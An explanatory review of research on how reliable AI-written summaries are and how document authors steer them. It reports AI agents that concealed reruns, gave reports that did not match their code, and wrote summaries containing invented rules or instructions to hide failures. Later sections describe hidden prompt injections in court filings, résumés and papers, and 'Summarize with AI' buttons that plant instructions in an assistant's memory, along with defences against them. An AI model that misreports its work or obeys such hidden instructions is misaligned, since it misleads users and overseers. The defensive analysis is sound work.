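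Kirgis and colleagues searched the logs and code and found no sign that the agent had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make its conclusions more attractive. The agent dropped appealing claims when the evidence went against them. Subagents invented or misstated results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught all five.

Yet the reviewers could hardly tell what the papers had found, even after Kirgis and colleagues had asked for a more readable version. One wrote that it was "impossible to quickly distill what is noise and what is important", and the other complained that the many hedges obscured the work. When automated reviewers criticized a draft, the agent tended to add a caveat and keep the weak experiment. It included so many limitations that it overloaded readers, whereas the models Peters and Chin-Yee tested omitted too many. The agent's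 final reports were also selective in one respect, since they cited a favourable verdict from the most lenient automated reviewer as important context, although stricter reviewers had rejected the drafts.

The two studies reached different conclusions about models' honesty, and the choice of model doesn't fully explain why. GPT-5.6 Sol concealed its reruns in Epoch AI's test but openly reported a negative result when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of their experiments with it. The difference may come from the tasks, because Epoch AI asked for a method that beat a given score, whereas a research paper can report a failure. But Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, and their graders knew that an AI had written them.

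Reports from a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, at first misled even a researcher who was looking for cheating. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes the researcher's review of runs that an automated grader had marked as cheating. Fable's descriptions of its solutions were so plausible that the researcher first assumed the grader was faulty. But the code used different numbers from the ones Fable had reported, which changed what the solution did. The researcher calls these findings, from a few days' work, very tentative.

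### When the source changes too

Readers can't rely on the source to check a summary if the model has been editing the source. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields, including accounts, recipes and computer code. They gave each model an editing task followed by its reverse. For example, a model would split an organization's ledger into separate files by expense type, then merge them back in date order. A perfect model would restore the original ledger, so any difference is damage.

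After ten such round trips, or 20 edits, the three best models had lost an average of 25 percent of the content. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 81 percent, Claude Opus 4.6 kept 73 percent and GPT-5.4 kept 72 percent. Longer documents lost more. GPT-5.4 kept 91 percent of the content in 1,000-token documents but only 60 percent in 10,000-token documents, which are still shorter than the alarm contract.

About 80 percent of the damage came from a few round trips that each destroyed at least a tenth of the document. Such a failure occurred in 6.5 percent of Gemini's runs within the first two edits, and in 38 percent by the twentieth. Finding the first few edits perfect would therefore give a reader little assurance about the rest. In the best models, most of the damage was content that was still there but wrong, which is harder to notice than missing content.

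A faithful summary of the damaged ledger could still give the wrong expenses, and the reader would need an untouched copy of the original to find the error. The test may have been harsher than everyday editing, because Laban and colleagues chose complex tasks and gave the models only basic tools or none. Most of the models handled Python code without loss. Still, the results are a good reason to keep the original of any document that a model will both edit and summarize.

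Agents also rely on summaries of their own earlier work. When a long task fills the context window, the software replaces the history with a summary the model writes, a step called compaction. The model continues from that summary and cannot tell which entries record something that happened and which are guesses. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) traced 35 failed runs to the action that caused the failure, and in 29 of them that action carried out a specific entry in the summary. Successful runs may follow their summaries just as closely, so this doesn't show how often an entry is wrong.

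Some of these summaries contain rules that nobody gave. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) found an invented restriction in 1.2 to 2.4 percent of agents' summaries and an invented permission in 0.1 to 1.3 percent. These are probably underestimates, because the researchers examined only summaries that an automatic filter had flagged. The paper also cites an OpenAI report that found instructions to hide failures or make up missing data in some summaries that models wrote during training. OpenAI flagged 2.15 percent of one model's summaries and 0.27 percent of another's. An agent that follows such an instruction may write a misleading final report for a user who never saw the summary.

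### Shortened reasoning

Many models write out long reasoning before answering, which users could compare with the final report. In Epoch AI's test, the transcript included an admission that the reruns were done to fish for good scores, but the write-up left it out.

But some companies show users only a shortened version of the reasoning. When OpenAI released its o1 model in September 2024, it hid the full reasoning and displayed a summary written by a model. Anthropic also summarized the reasoning of its Claude 4 models in 2025. A summary is easier to read, but it creates another place where information can be hidden. A remark about fishing for checkpoints might take up one line among thousands, and a summarizer could leave it out as a minor technical detail.

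Smyth and colleagues cite earlier research in which even the full text of models' reasoning left out what had determined their answers. An accurate summary of that reasoning can therefore still omit the cause. The record of an agent's commands is better evidence of what it did, such as whether it opened a file, than its reasoning, whether full or summarized.

### Proofs that a computer can check

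In mathematics, a reader can sometimes confirm a result without trusting the summary. If the mathematician or model writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, a program called a proof assistant, such as Lean, can check the proof. It accepts the proof only if every step follows fixed logical rules, so a misleading summary can't make a faulty proof pass.

A person still has to confirm that the formal theorem is the one the summary describes. Suppose an agent reports a proof that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the formal version omits the word "prime", the theorem becomes trivial, since 10, for example, is 9 plus 1. Lean would correctly accept the proof, but it would prove almost nothing. A summary that keeps the refund and drops the condition on activation makes the same kind of error.

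Definitions can cause subtler mismatches. In Lean, 3 minus 5 equals 0 if the numbers are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), because natural numbers can't be negative. A formula that looks right to a mathematician can therefore mean something else. The reader also has to check which unproved assumptions the proof uses, and Lean can list them.

This still saves a great deal of reading. A proof may run to thousands of lines, but people need to read carefully only the theorem and the definitions specific to it, which may fit on a page or two. The method doesn't check claims that a theorem is new or important, which were among the things Epoch AI's agents exaggerated. It also works only for claims precise enough to write in a formal language, so "this drug is safe" or "the review is complete" would first need an exact definition.

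## How do people and markets act on AI summaries?

People find reading easier with an AI summary, and investors who get one ask more questions and trade more. It is less certain that they understand more, and they tend to focus on whatever the summary highlights. The decision flips in the previous sections came from models acting as investors. Experiments with human readers show different problems, and studies of whole markets have reached conflicting results on whether the tools make investors better informed.

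### A summary beside the contract

Huang, August and Sundaram designed *TermSight* to help people read the original terms of service rather than to replace them. The software splits each policy into short passages, and GPT-4o summarizes each one in at most 12 words. The summaries appear in a column next to the contract, in red if the passage favours the company, green if it favours the user and yellow if it favours neither. Stronger colours mark passages that matter to the particular reader, such as someone who buys on a site but never sells.

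Twenty people tried TermSight on the real terms of Reddit and of Poshmark, an online marketplace, with the companies' names removed. Each set of terms had 14 or 15 policies. Participants read one set with TermSight and the other in a plain reader with a table of contents, with ten minutes for each. They then rated the experience and answered six multiple-choice questions about each set.

Participants rated TermSight better on all seven measures of the experience, including how much effort the reading took and how well they thought they had understood the terms. Nineteen of the 20 preferred it. But on average they answered only 2.00 of the six questions correctly with TermSight, compared with 2.15 without it. They recalled slightly more facts with it, 1.54 compared with 1.30, but that difference could easily be chance.

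With only 20 participants, the study could have missed a small improvement. The quiz was also demanding, because the researchers wrote questions that people could answer fully only from the original text. Still, participants felt they understood more, even though their answers showed no detectable improvement.

TermSight kept all the text of the social media terms, but its readers still missed most of what the quiz covered, perhaps mainly because so much of the text was relevant. TermSight classified 172 of the 759 passages as relevant to the reader, and the quiz depended on six of them.

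Nineteen participants clicked on summaries to read the original, 17 times on average, and ten clicked from the original back to a summary to check their understanding. Nineteen relied mainly on the summaries at least some of the time, while nine read at least one policy mainly in the original, partly because they worried about AI mistakes. The researchers paid participants to read, and the original was one click away, so people at home would probably check less.

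Six participants compared the summaries with the contract at the start to decide how much to trust them. One found that they matched and said, "I trusted it enough for the rest of the time." This check is sensible but offers little protection against rare errors. When the researchers checked 116 passages, they found five whose colour misrepresented whom the passage favoured or how relevant it was. If such errors are spread evenly, a reader who checks ten passages has a 64 percent chance of finding nothing wrong. At the same rate, about 33 of the 759 passages in the social media terms would have a misleading colour. Participants said they read the bright red passages first and skimmed the pale ones, so they could easily miss a harmful clause coloured pale yellow.

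Companies' own summaries can mislead too. Before building TermSight, the researchers watched 20 other people read the terms of large online services. Three used a summary at the top of a policy to get an overview, then found that it had left out important details. One of them read further and discovered that the company could close her account for no reason.

### When summaries improve understanding

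*RELAY* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026), a study of health information, had a more favourable result. Its 50 participants, who had no medical training, each learned about six scientific reviews. For three, they read a plain-language summary by experts. For the other three, they asked a chatbot based on GPT-5.2 at least three questions, then read a summary it had tailored to the conversation. Participants understood the tailored summaries better and rated them more highly.

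The study's design somewhat favours the chatbot. The expert summaries always came first, so participants may have improved with practice, and the conversation gave them extra time with the material. Only 50 of the 83 people who completed the first stage finished the study, and those who stayed may have been keener readers.

The quiz also differed from the one on terms of service. It covered the purpose and main results of each review, and a plain-language summary contained enough to answer it. A tailored summary can evidently teach people the main findings of a medical review, but it may not help them find an exception in clause 88 of a contract.

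Chan and colleagues tested five models and found that tailoring a summary to the reader could add unsupported claims and reinforce the reader's existing bias. Someone who hopes a treatment works and asks only about its benefits might get an accurate summary of the benefits but learn little about the side effects.

Tailored summaries may also help skilled readers most. LeCompte's *Usefulness of AI Chatbots to Individual Investors* describes a 2024 experiment, "AI, Investment Decisions, and Inequality", by Alex Kim, David Kim, Muhn, Nikolaev and So. They had ChatGPT 4o write two summaries of earnings calls from 200 companies, one for people with little financial knowledge and one for people with college-level knowledge and investing experience. Participants were randomly given a transcript or one of the two summaries, then forecast whether the company's earnings would rise and divided an imaginary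 $1,000 among two similar companies and cash.

Summaries matched to the reader's level improved forecasts for both groups compared with the full transcript. Accuracy rose by 18 percent for the skilled investors but by only 7 percent for the others. If the skilled investors were already ahead, the summaries widened the gap. The less skilled investors may have gained less because their simpler summaries left out details that a good forecast requires.

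Three of the five researchers also wrote *Bloated Disclosures*, the paper on shortened filings that Kim and colleagues later withdrew. The newer study uses a different method, and the withdrawal isn't evidence against it, but its findings would be more convincing if another team reproduced them.

### Attention follows the summary

A summary can also affect what people ask. In *Enhancing Investor Engagement with AI-Summarized Disclosures*, Wong, Yi and colleagues (2024) ran a field experiment during companies' online conference calls with investors, who received an AI summary of the annual report for some of the companies. Those companies received 46 percent more questions than the others, and the questions were closer to the topics in the summaries.

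The increase is good evidence of engagement, since a summary gives people who have never opened an annual report something to ask about. But the change in topics shows that the summary also steered attention. The person or model that chooses its contents therefore has some influence over which subjects managers have to discuss in front of everyone on the call.

Whether this steering does harm depends on whether investors ask fewer questions about other topics. Suppose a company normally gets ten questions, four on subjects that the summary covers and six on other subjects, such as its pension debts. With the summary, it gets about 15. If nine are on the summary's subjects and six on the rest, investors are asking as many questions as before about what the summary left out. If the split is 12 and three, they are asking half as many. The 46 percent increase and the shift in topics would fit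 either case. In the second, the summary would help a company that wanted to avoid questions about an embarrassing pension debt, even though investors were more engaged overall.

Later questions might correct this. In an HEC Paris article, Xitong Li describes how investors who use AI tools often start with broad questions and gradually move to more specific ones, such as comparisons and financial statement analysis. Li suggests the tools may shape how investors phrase their next question. This could ease the awareness problem, but only for topics the earlier answers mention.

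News summaries have a similar effect. The Wall Street Journal tested AI summaries in a "Key Points" box above its articles. According to Futurism's *Who asked for this?*, the label saying a machine wrote them was in a menu behind an information icon, so most readers probably didn't know. Tony Cho, Allen Huang, Joseph Pacelli and Kristina Rennekamp studied 1,734 of the newspaper's articles about 158 companies, published between July 2024 and June 2025. About a third had an AI summary, according to LeCompte's *Effects of AI-generated Financial News Summaries*.

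Newspaper articles with summaries led to more trading and stronger market reactions, according to Poets&Quants' *New Harvard Business School Research Takes Aim at Some of AI's Biggest Assumptions* (2026). This kind of comparison can mislead if the newspaper was more likely to summarize important stories, which would move share prices anyway. A stronger reaction is an improvement only if the new price is right. If investors overreact to a highlighted point, the price should drift back over the following weeks.

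The researchers also ran an experiment in which business school graduate students were randomly assigned to read news articles with or without a summary. The students with summaries understood and remembered the full article better, although they focused on the highlighted points. This finding runs against the common worry that people read the summary and skim the rest. But the students had the full article in front of them and needed only a few minutes to read it, so the result is better evidence about summaries that introduce a short text than about summaries that replace a long contract.

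### Confidence without knowledge

An interactive chatbot can make people more confident while teaching them less than static text. In *Interactivity and Illusions of Ability*, Croom (2025) tested this with 264 accounting students, who answered questions about the earnings releases of two invented companies. One group typed questions to "FinGPT", a chatbot that Croom built on GPT-3.5, and watched it type out the answers. Another group saw the same questions and answers as static text. A third group had no AI help. Afterwards, the students took a ten-question quiz and rated how well they could handle this kind of financial information without assistance.

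| Measure | No AI | Static AI text | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz score, out of 10 | 4.6 | 6.7 | 6.1 |
| Self-rated ability, from 1 to 11 | 6.1 | 6.2 | 6.7 |

The static text raised the quiz score by two points and left self-rated ability almost unchanged. The chatbot raised the score by less, and its users thought more highly of their own skills. Croom suggests that directing the conversation makes people feel in control of the answers, so they mistake some of the tool's ability for their own. They may also remember how they got the information instead of the information itself.

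The evidence is stronger for the lower quiz scores than for the higher self-rated ability. If the format made no difference, a gap in quiz scores as large as the one between the chatbot and static text would occur by chance about 1 percent of the time. For self-rated ability, the probability is about 7 percent. Croom reports half of that 7 percent because he tested only for an increase, which his theory predicted.

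Two further experiments had similar results. In one, 120 students all typed their own questions into a chatbot, but some used a slower, clumsier version. Those with the smoother version again rated their ability about half a point higher. The other involved 389 people who had invested in shares. With difficult questions, chatbot users felt more comfortable evaluating the company than people who read static text, at 8.5 compared with 7.9 on the same scale. With easy questions, there was no reliable difference. Croom argues that when people could not have done a task alone, the tool contributes more ability that they can mistake for their own.

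He had also expected the chatbot to raise people's willingness to invest by more after difficult questions than after easy ones, but it didn't. A further analysis linked the chatbot to greater confidence after difficult questions, and that confidence to greater willingness to invest, but this is weaker evidence than a difference in the choices themselves.

Croom limited FinGPT to the information in the planned answers so that both groups could learn the same things. This isolates the effect of the format, but it removes the main advantage of a real chatbot, that readers can ask about something a summary left out. In the study by Chan and colleagues, readers' own questions shaped the information they received. A chatbot could therefore be better for someone who knows what to ask, while a plain page may be better for someone who wants a general overview.

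### What happens in markets

Enough investors now use these tools that they could plausibly affect share prices. Blankespoor, Croom and Grant (2024), in *Generative AI and Investor Processing of Financial Information*, surveyed 2,175 individual investors and found that nearly half already used AI to process financial information or make investment decisions. Most research on markets compares trading or forecasts before and after a change in access to AI.

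Toghrul Aghbabali, Kee Chung and Sahn-Wook Huh, at the University at Buffalo, studied the release of ChatGPT. They scored companies by how much useful insight an AI system could draw from their filings for a non-expert. Companies with long, complex filings tended to score highest, and the researchers looked for larger changes in trading in their shares. UB School of Management's *When AI reads the fine print, markets begin to shift* describes the results. Ko and colleagues studied a narrower product, the AI summaries of earnings calls that Bloomberg offers to analysts.

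In the other two studies, people lost access to ChatGPT. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025) examines Italy's temporary ban. Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025) reproduces the abstract of a study of ChatGPT outages. The table compares all four studies. The bid-ask spread in the table is the gap between the prices at which traders can buy and sell a share. It tends to widen when traders fear that the other side knows more than they do.

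| Study | Change | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| UB School of Management | ChatGPT becomes available | Smaller information gaps between investors and lower trading costs, for companies with high scores |
| Ko and colleagues | Bloomberg adds AI summaries of calls | Analysts' forecasts differ more, and their average is further from the actual result |
| *The impact of generative AI on information processing* | Italy bans ChatGPT | Less accurate forecasts and wider bid-ask spreads |
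| Marginal Revolution | ChatGPT breaks down | Less trading, and signs of less trading by well-informed investors |

The Buffalo result and that of Ko and colleagues could both hold, despite their apparent conflict, because they concern different people. Trading costs depend partly on how far ordinary investors lag behind professionals, while forecasts come from the professionals. AI could help an investor who used to read nothing and also mislead an analyst who used to listen to the whole call.

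Suppose four analysts listen to a call and forecast profits of $1.88, $1.90, $1.92 and $1.94 per share, and the company then earns $1.90. Their average forecast is off by one cent, and the highest and lowest are six cents apart. Now suppose the last two analysts instead rely on a summary that omits a warning about costs, and raise their forecasts to $2.02 and $2.04. The average is now off by six cents, and the range is 16 cents, so both of Ko and colleagues' measures get worse. But an individual investor who knew nothing about the call may still be better informed after reading the same summary. The trading data could therefore improve while the forecasts get worse.

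Another possible explanation is that analysts disagree more because the summaries save them time, which they spend on their own research. If that research were good and the analysts' errors were unrelated, the average forecast should have become more accurate, but Ko and colleagues found that it became less accurate. Their findings are preliminary, and other events around the time Bloomberg introduced the summaries could have made profits harder to predict.

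The kind of tool may also matter. Italian analysts' forecasts got worse when ChatGPT was banned, whereas those in the study by Ko and colleagues got worse after AI summaries were introduced. With ChatGPT, analysts can choose the document and ask their own questions, but with a ready-made summary, the choice of what is important has already been made. The Italian study is more convincing because a regulator set the date of the ban, and the harm was greater among analysts whose earlier reports showed signs of AI use.

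Individual investors rarely use AI to summarize company filings and often prefer summaries that someone else has prepared, according to research described by CUHK Business School. Many of the investors in Blankespoor, Croom and Grant's survey may therefore use AI for other things, such as market news. If so, it is unclear how ChatGPT could have narrowed the gap in understanding filings, as the Buffalo study reports, unless the benefit reached individuals through journalists, brokers or other intermediaries. The university's account also carries a note that AI wrote it and a staff member edited it, so it calls for the same caution as any other AI summary.

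The findings of the Buffalo study and the study of ChatGPT's breakdowns also seem to conflict on well-informed trading. It declined after ChatGPT's release in the Buffalo study, but in the other study it appeared to decline whenever ChatGPT stopped working. Different timescales could explain this. The breakdowns had the strongest effect on companies that had just published news and those with many short-term institutional shareholders, who profit from reacting first. ChatGPT may help such investors in the hours after an announcement and still reduce, over months, the advantage of having read a complicated filing.

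Narrowing information gaps may not improve investors' decisions. The Buffalo researchers also found that individual investors' trades became more alike after ChatGPT's release, and that AI influenced trading more after good news than after bad. Investors can reach the same conclusion from a disclosure because they all understood it or because they all missed the same caveat. Missing the same caveat is a particular danger when many of them use one model.

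## Can the author of a document steer what the summary says?

An author can steer a summary to some extent by choosing the words, order and format of a truthful document or by planting instructions that only a machine will read. Researchers have good evidence that companies adapt their reports to machines, but much less on how often this changes a summary, because most have studied the documents rather than what models write about them.

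### Words that machines count

Companies were writing for software long before chatbots. Luke Ellis, chief executive of the investment firm Man Group, took coaching to avoid phrases that trading algorithms might treat as negative for his company's shares. Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening*, tested whether this was common, using more than 300,000 annual and quarterly reports that US companies filed between 2004 and 2016.

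To find out which companies had many machine readers, the researchers used the US securities regulator's log of downloads from its filings website. They counted a visitor as a machine if it downloaded reports from more than 50 companies in one day. Machine downloads rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016, when they made up 78 percent of the total. Half of the ten heaviest users were hedge funds that trade by computer, such as Renaissance Technologies and Two Sigma. Since a download doesn't prove that anyone analysed the file, the researchers also measured how much of each company belonged to investment firms that advertised AI jobs.

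Companies with many machine readers tend to be larger and more heavily traded, so they might write differently for other reasons. Cao and colleagues therefore looked for an event that changed what the machines reacted to. In 2011, Loughran and McDonald published a list of words that are negative in a financial context. Analysts had often used a general dictionary from Harvard, but almost three quarters of its negative words, such as "liability", are neutral in finance. If companies were writing for software, those with many machine readers should have dropped words on the new list after 2011 but kept using words on the old one.

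Negative words on the new list made up 1.63 percent of the average report, and after 2011 that share fell by about 0.1 percentage points for each standard deviation increase in machine downloads. In a report of 50,000 words, that would be about 50 fewer negative words out of 815. Words on the Harvard list showed no such drop, which suggests that some writers replaced words on the new list with synonyms. Before 2011, the share had followed the same trend in reports with many machine readers and in those with few. Across all companies, the words that declined most included "restatement", "misstatement" and "omitted".

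Companies also had less bad news to report as they recovered from the 2008 financial crisis. But the result held when the researchers controlled for restatements, restructurings and forced departures of chief executives. And a general recovery doesn't explain why the change was larger where more machines were reading.

The researchers found a similar change after 2018, when Google released BERT, a language model that interprets words in context. Compared with other companies, those with more investors equipped with AI then reduced the share of sentences that a financial version of BERT classed as negative. This result is more relevant to current summarizers, which also interpret words in context, but it covers only 2016 to 2019.

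Companies that would soon need to raise money avoided negative words more than other companies did, and those in industries with a high risk of lawsuits avoided them less. The prospect of defending a report in court evidently discourages even truthful rewording.

All of this predates ChatGPT. Replacing "restatement" with "revision of earlier figures" might work against a program that counts words, but a current chatbot would probably interpret both correctly. To influence a chatbot's summary, an author has to affect which facts it includes and which parts of a sentence it keeps.

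### Qualifiers, formats and padding

Public relations firms already offer advice on this. Everything PR's *The New Rules of AI-Readable Disclosures* (2026) tells companies to open a sentence with the claim and subordinate the qualifier. The same site's *ChatGPT Reads Your Earnings Call. It Cuts the Caveats* (2025) shows how a summary can drop such a qualifier. A manager mentions a modest slowdown in sales to large businesses, offset by strength among medium-sized ones, and the summary reports the strength but omits the slowdown. This is one illustration from a trade site, but it matches the loss of context that Lee and colleagues measured in summaries of company filings.

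The alarm contract shows how a seller could use the advice without writing anything false. Suppose clause 12 said, "Customers may return the alarm within 60 days for a full refund, subject to clause 88." This is more candid than the original clause, which didn't mention the exception. But a summarizer with little space can keep the first twelve words and drop the last four. A seller drafting for machines could instead protect the caveat by writing, "Customers who have not activated the alarm may return it within 60 days for a full refund." The condition is now part of the description of who gets the refund, so a model is less likely to drop it.

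A document's format matters when a chatbot has to search for it. Researchers from USTP, an Austrian university, and two partner organizations examined more than 2,500 ChatGPT prompts and answers about 20 listed companies. In 85 percent of cases, the answers referred to the companies' own content. Annual reports published as web pages appeared three times as often as PDFs and led to more accurate answers, according to Euro Security's *Study: AI-optimized reporting* (2026). One of the partners was a consulting agency, and the 20 companies may have differed in ways other than format. Still, a company could publish its highlights as a web page and leave an embarrassing annex in a PDF that chatbots are less likely to use.

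Much of the advice on format is harmless. DFIN (2026), which helps companies prepare filings, recommends tagging data accurately and making the text match the financial tables. Both help any reader find the right number.

A discloser can also weaken the influence of a risk warning by adding unrelated prose, as experiments by Liu and Liu showed. Companies may now be padding their disclosures this way unintentionally. Esade's *When AI writes risk* describes a study of more than five million sentences from risk disclosures filed between 2019 and 2024. Text written with AI was easier to read but more repetitive and less specific to the company, and investors reacted less to reports that contained more of it. Those companies may have had less news to report, but generic sentences around a specific warning resemble what Liu and Liu tested.

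### Moving paragraphs

Bradford Levy's students at the University of Chicago try to make a model respond more favourably to a company's disclosure by rearranging it without changing any sentences, for example by moving a later section of the annual report to the front. Other students then try to undo the bias. Bloomberg Government described the exercise in May 2026.

The article doesn't give the size of the effect or identify the models, but reordering probably works best on small, cheap ones, which are more sensitive to position. The article also reports that some companies draft filings so that AI models are more likely to miss or play down unwelcome information. It doesn't name a company or describe a filing, so this remains an allegation, though the class exercise at least demonstrates that companies could do it.

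Wesley Gray, who runs an asset management firm, is more hopeful in the same article. He argues that companies used to be able to bury information deep in a document, but now "everyone has a supercomputer." He is probably right about facts that an investor already wants to find. Reordering a document could still affect what the summary includes when an investor asks only for the main points.

Investors can also use models that flag surprising sentences and paragraphs, rather than asking a model for the main points. In *Uncovering Information*, Costello, Levy and Nikolaev (2023) trained such models on financial text to represent what investors would already expect a particular company to write. This kind of tool could pick out an unusual warning even in a dull section, although an author who knew how it worked could try to make the warning look routine.

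### Scoring reports for machine-friendly writing

Keren Bar-Hava of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem has tried to measure how much companies now write with AI readers in mind. *The Risks of Algorithm-Written MD&As* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) describes her study of 80 texts in which the managers of 20 large US companies discussed their results between 2021 and 2024. ChatGPT and Gemini gave each text two scores from 0 to 5. The "AI Orientation Score" rises with features such as structured formatting, an impersonal tone and consistent language. The "AI Manipulation Exposure Index" rises with warning signs such as vague promises, missing performance figures and cheerful language despite poor results.

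Orientation scores rose steadily over the four years, and manipulation scores were significantly higher for companies in weak financial condition. By 2024, more than 60 percent of the companies scored high on both. Bar-Hava believes managers of struggling companies now write clearly for algorithms, whereas research from 2008 found that they tended to hide behind complicated language.

The scores can't show whether companies are trying to steer AI summaries. Structured formatting and consistent terms also help human readers, so a rising orientation score could just reflect better writing. The link between weak finances and manipulation is partly built into the index, because it counts cheerful language as a warning sign only when results are poor.

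The close agreement between ChatGPT and Gemini may be weaker evidence that the scores are robust than Bar-Hava suggests, because both models followed the same scoring rules and may share the same biases. The study also didn't test whether a high-scoring text gets a more favorable summary, which is what an investor would need to know. The sample included only 20 very large companies, so the scores are more useful for choosing which reports to examine closely than for showing how common manipulation is.

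### When a machine's mistakes protect silence

A company can also influence its readers by withholding information that it has no duty to disclose. In *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing*, Bertomeu and his co-authors use a mathematical model to show how AI could make this more attractive, even if AI never misses a real disclosure.

In the model, a manager knows the company's true value and either discloses it truthfully or stays silent. Human readers sometimes miss a disclosure, so when they see none, they can't tell whether the company is hiding bad news or they overlooked something it published. An AI reader catches every disclosure, but the model makes the deliberately extreme assumption that when a company is silent, the AI invents a random value and presents it as real. The invented values follow the same distribution as the true ones, so investors can't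 identify them by size alone unless they are too low for any company to have disclosed voluntarily.

The table shows the results of the model's equation for an invented case in which companies' values are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and human readers miss one disclosure in five.

| Investors' chance of relying on AI | Companies that stay silent |
|---|---|
| 0% | Those worth less than 31 |
| 50% | Those worth less than 39 |
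| 100% | Those worth less than 50 |

Weak companies benefit from staying silent because an AI error can make them look strong. Investors know this and trust everything the AI reports less, which hurts companies that disclose. When all investors rely on AI, half of the companies stay silent, and these are worth 25 on average. If the AI then reports a value of 70, the figure is equally likely to be real or invented. Investors will therefore pay only 47.5, halfway between 70 and 25, even if the company is worth 70.

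Bertomeu and colleagues tested this prediction with forecasts that managers publish voluntarily, usually about future earnings. They compared companies that had analysts with technical skills or degrees, who were more likely to use AI, with companies that did not. The two groups followed similar trends until the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Afterwards, companies with technical analysts published fewer forecasts relative to the others, a drop equal to 19.8 percent of the average rate. The drop was larger for companies with foreign operations, which are harder for AI to analyze. Share prices reflected the remaining forecasts faster, but the researchers found no overall increase in the information that prices contained.

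They also checked whether ChatGPT invented forecasts. They asked GPT-3.5 100 times about each of 100 companies, 50 that had published an earnings forecast for 2020 and 50 that hadn't. The model invented a forecast in 61.5 percent of its answers about the companies that hadn't published one. For the companies that had, it wrongly answered that there was no forecast 23.3 percent of the time.

However, GPT-3.5 was answering from memory, and a current summarizer with the filing in its context window should make far fewer mistakes of this kind. It may still make some, since GPT-4o gave Dewri plausible reasons for data collection that were not in the privacy policy it was given. The comparison of companies is also open to doubt, because those with technical analysts may have been more exposed to AI in their own business, which could have made their earnings harder to forecast.

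Better reading technology can also lead companies to disclose more. Liu and Liu cite earlier research by Blankespoor, who found that companies gave more detail after a rule made their filings easier to process. This is compatible with the model by Bertomeu and colleagues, in which a more reliable AI leads to more disclosure. Whether AI encourages companies to disclose or withhold information therefore depends partly on how often it makes up missing information instead of reporting that it is missing.

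### Hidden instructions

A hidden instruction is text that people don't see but a model reads and may follow. The lawyers Bush and Gray explain in *Prompt Injection Hacking* that it can work because a model receives the user's request and the document as one stream of text, without a firm boundary between instructions and material to analyse. If the seller of the alarm added an invisible line asking AI systems to leave out clause 88, a vulnerable summarizer might treat the line as part of the buyer's request.

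Authors have hidden text in documents to influence AI reviewers and résumé-screening software. Schneier, in *Hiding Prompt Injections in Academic Papers*, describes 17 research papers that contained concealed requests for favourable reviews, with lead authors from 14 institutions. Bush and Gray cite a study of nearly 200,000 real résumés, about 1 percent of which had hidden content for screening software. More than 90 percent of those résumés hid invented facts, such as skills or jobs, rather than instructions to the model.

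Companies have used a related method behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI". Clicking a button opens the user's own AI assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that its security researchers had found more than 50 different such prompts, from 31 companies in 14 industries, in 60 days of email traffic.

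The method targets the assistant's memory, so the summary itself might be accurate, and the effect could appear weeks later, when the user has forgotten the button and asks which product to buy. All the companies were real businesses rather than criminal groups, and some were in health and finance. Free tools made the method easy to adopt. Microsoft found that success varied between assistants and over time, but it didn't report how often the prompts changed a recommendation. Microsoft sells both an assistant and security software, which gives it good access to the data and a commercial interest in the subject.

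Courts have begun to punish hidden text. On May 12, 2026, a labour court in Parauapebas, Brazil, fined two lawyers about 84,000 reais ($16,500), a tenth of the value of the case, for putting a command in white text on a white background in a petition. According to Bush and Gray, the command was meant for Galileu, an AI tool that helps Brazilian labour judges draft decisions. Galileu detected and blocked it. The court ruled that the lawyers had breached their duty of good faith as soon as they inserted the command, whether or not it worked. It also referred them to the bar association.

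A week earlier, CIJMG (2026), an advisory body of the courts in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais, had recommended that judges penalize hidden prompts and report them to the bar and prosecutors. In July, the state court of Acre (TJAC) endorsed that advice in its *Adesão à Nota Técnica CIJMG Nº 19/2026* (2026), which treats hiding prompts as a form of bad-faith litigation.

The first known American sanction followed on August 6, as Bush and Gray (2026) report in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*. Matthew Elliott, representing himself against the New York Bariatric Group in Connecticut, had filed motions with invisible text telling any AI to take his side. Judge Walter Spader noticed odd white space while reading the papers in print. He found that the text violated the good-faith certification that accompanies a filing and took away Elliott's right to file electronically.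 SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection in court* (2026) reports that Spader called it "serious litigation abuse."

These cases involve court papers, résumés, research articles and web buttons. They don't show that companies put hidden instructions in consumer contracts or annual reports, where the author is easy to identify and the document stays on record for years.

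### Defences against hidden text

The most direct defence is to give the model only what a person could see. By Thomson Reuters' own account in *When a filing says one thing to the judge*, its legal assistant CoCounsel does this with optical character recognition, which reads each page of an uploaded Word or PDF file as an image. White text on a white background doesn't show up in that image, so it never reaches the model. The method can't stop an instruction in visible print, perhaps on page 60 of a contract that nobody reads.

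Silently removing hidden text also keeps the reader from learning that the author tried to deceive the machine. Comparing the visible page with the text that software extracts from the file can reveal the attempt. Bush and Gray recommend this comparison, and *PhantomLint* (2025) presents a tool for detecting hidden prompts in documents. A person has to review the results because invisible text also has legitimate uses. Scanned documents often contain an invisible text layer that makes them searchable, and hidden labels help blind readers.

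Microsoft says its products also filter known attacks, separate the user's instructions from outside content, and let users view and delete what the assistant remembers. Some previously reported attacks no longer worked when Microsoft tried them. But Bush and Gray warn that no current method reliably stops a determined attacker at the level of the model. They advise organizations to assume that some attacks will succeed and to limit what the AI tool can do, for instance by keeping a person in charge of important decisions.

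### Why visible drafting is harder to police

Hidden instructions are deceptive because the author sends the AI a message that the reader cannot see or answer. Judge Spader compared Elliott's text to an improper private communication with a judge. Some hidden text is legitimate, such as a searchable layer that repeats what is on the page, but an invisible instruction to favour one side has no honest purpose. Such an instruction is strong evidence of intent, and under the Brazilian ruling nobody has to prove that it worked.

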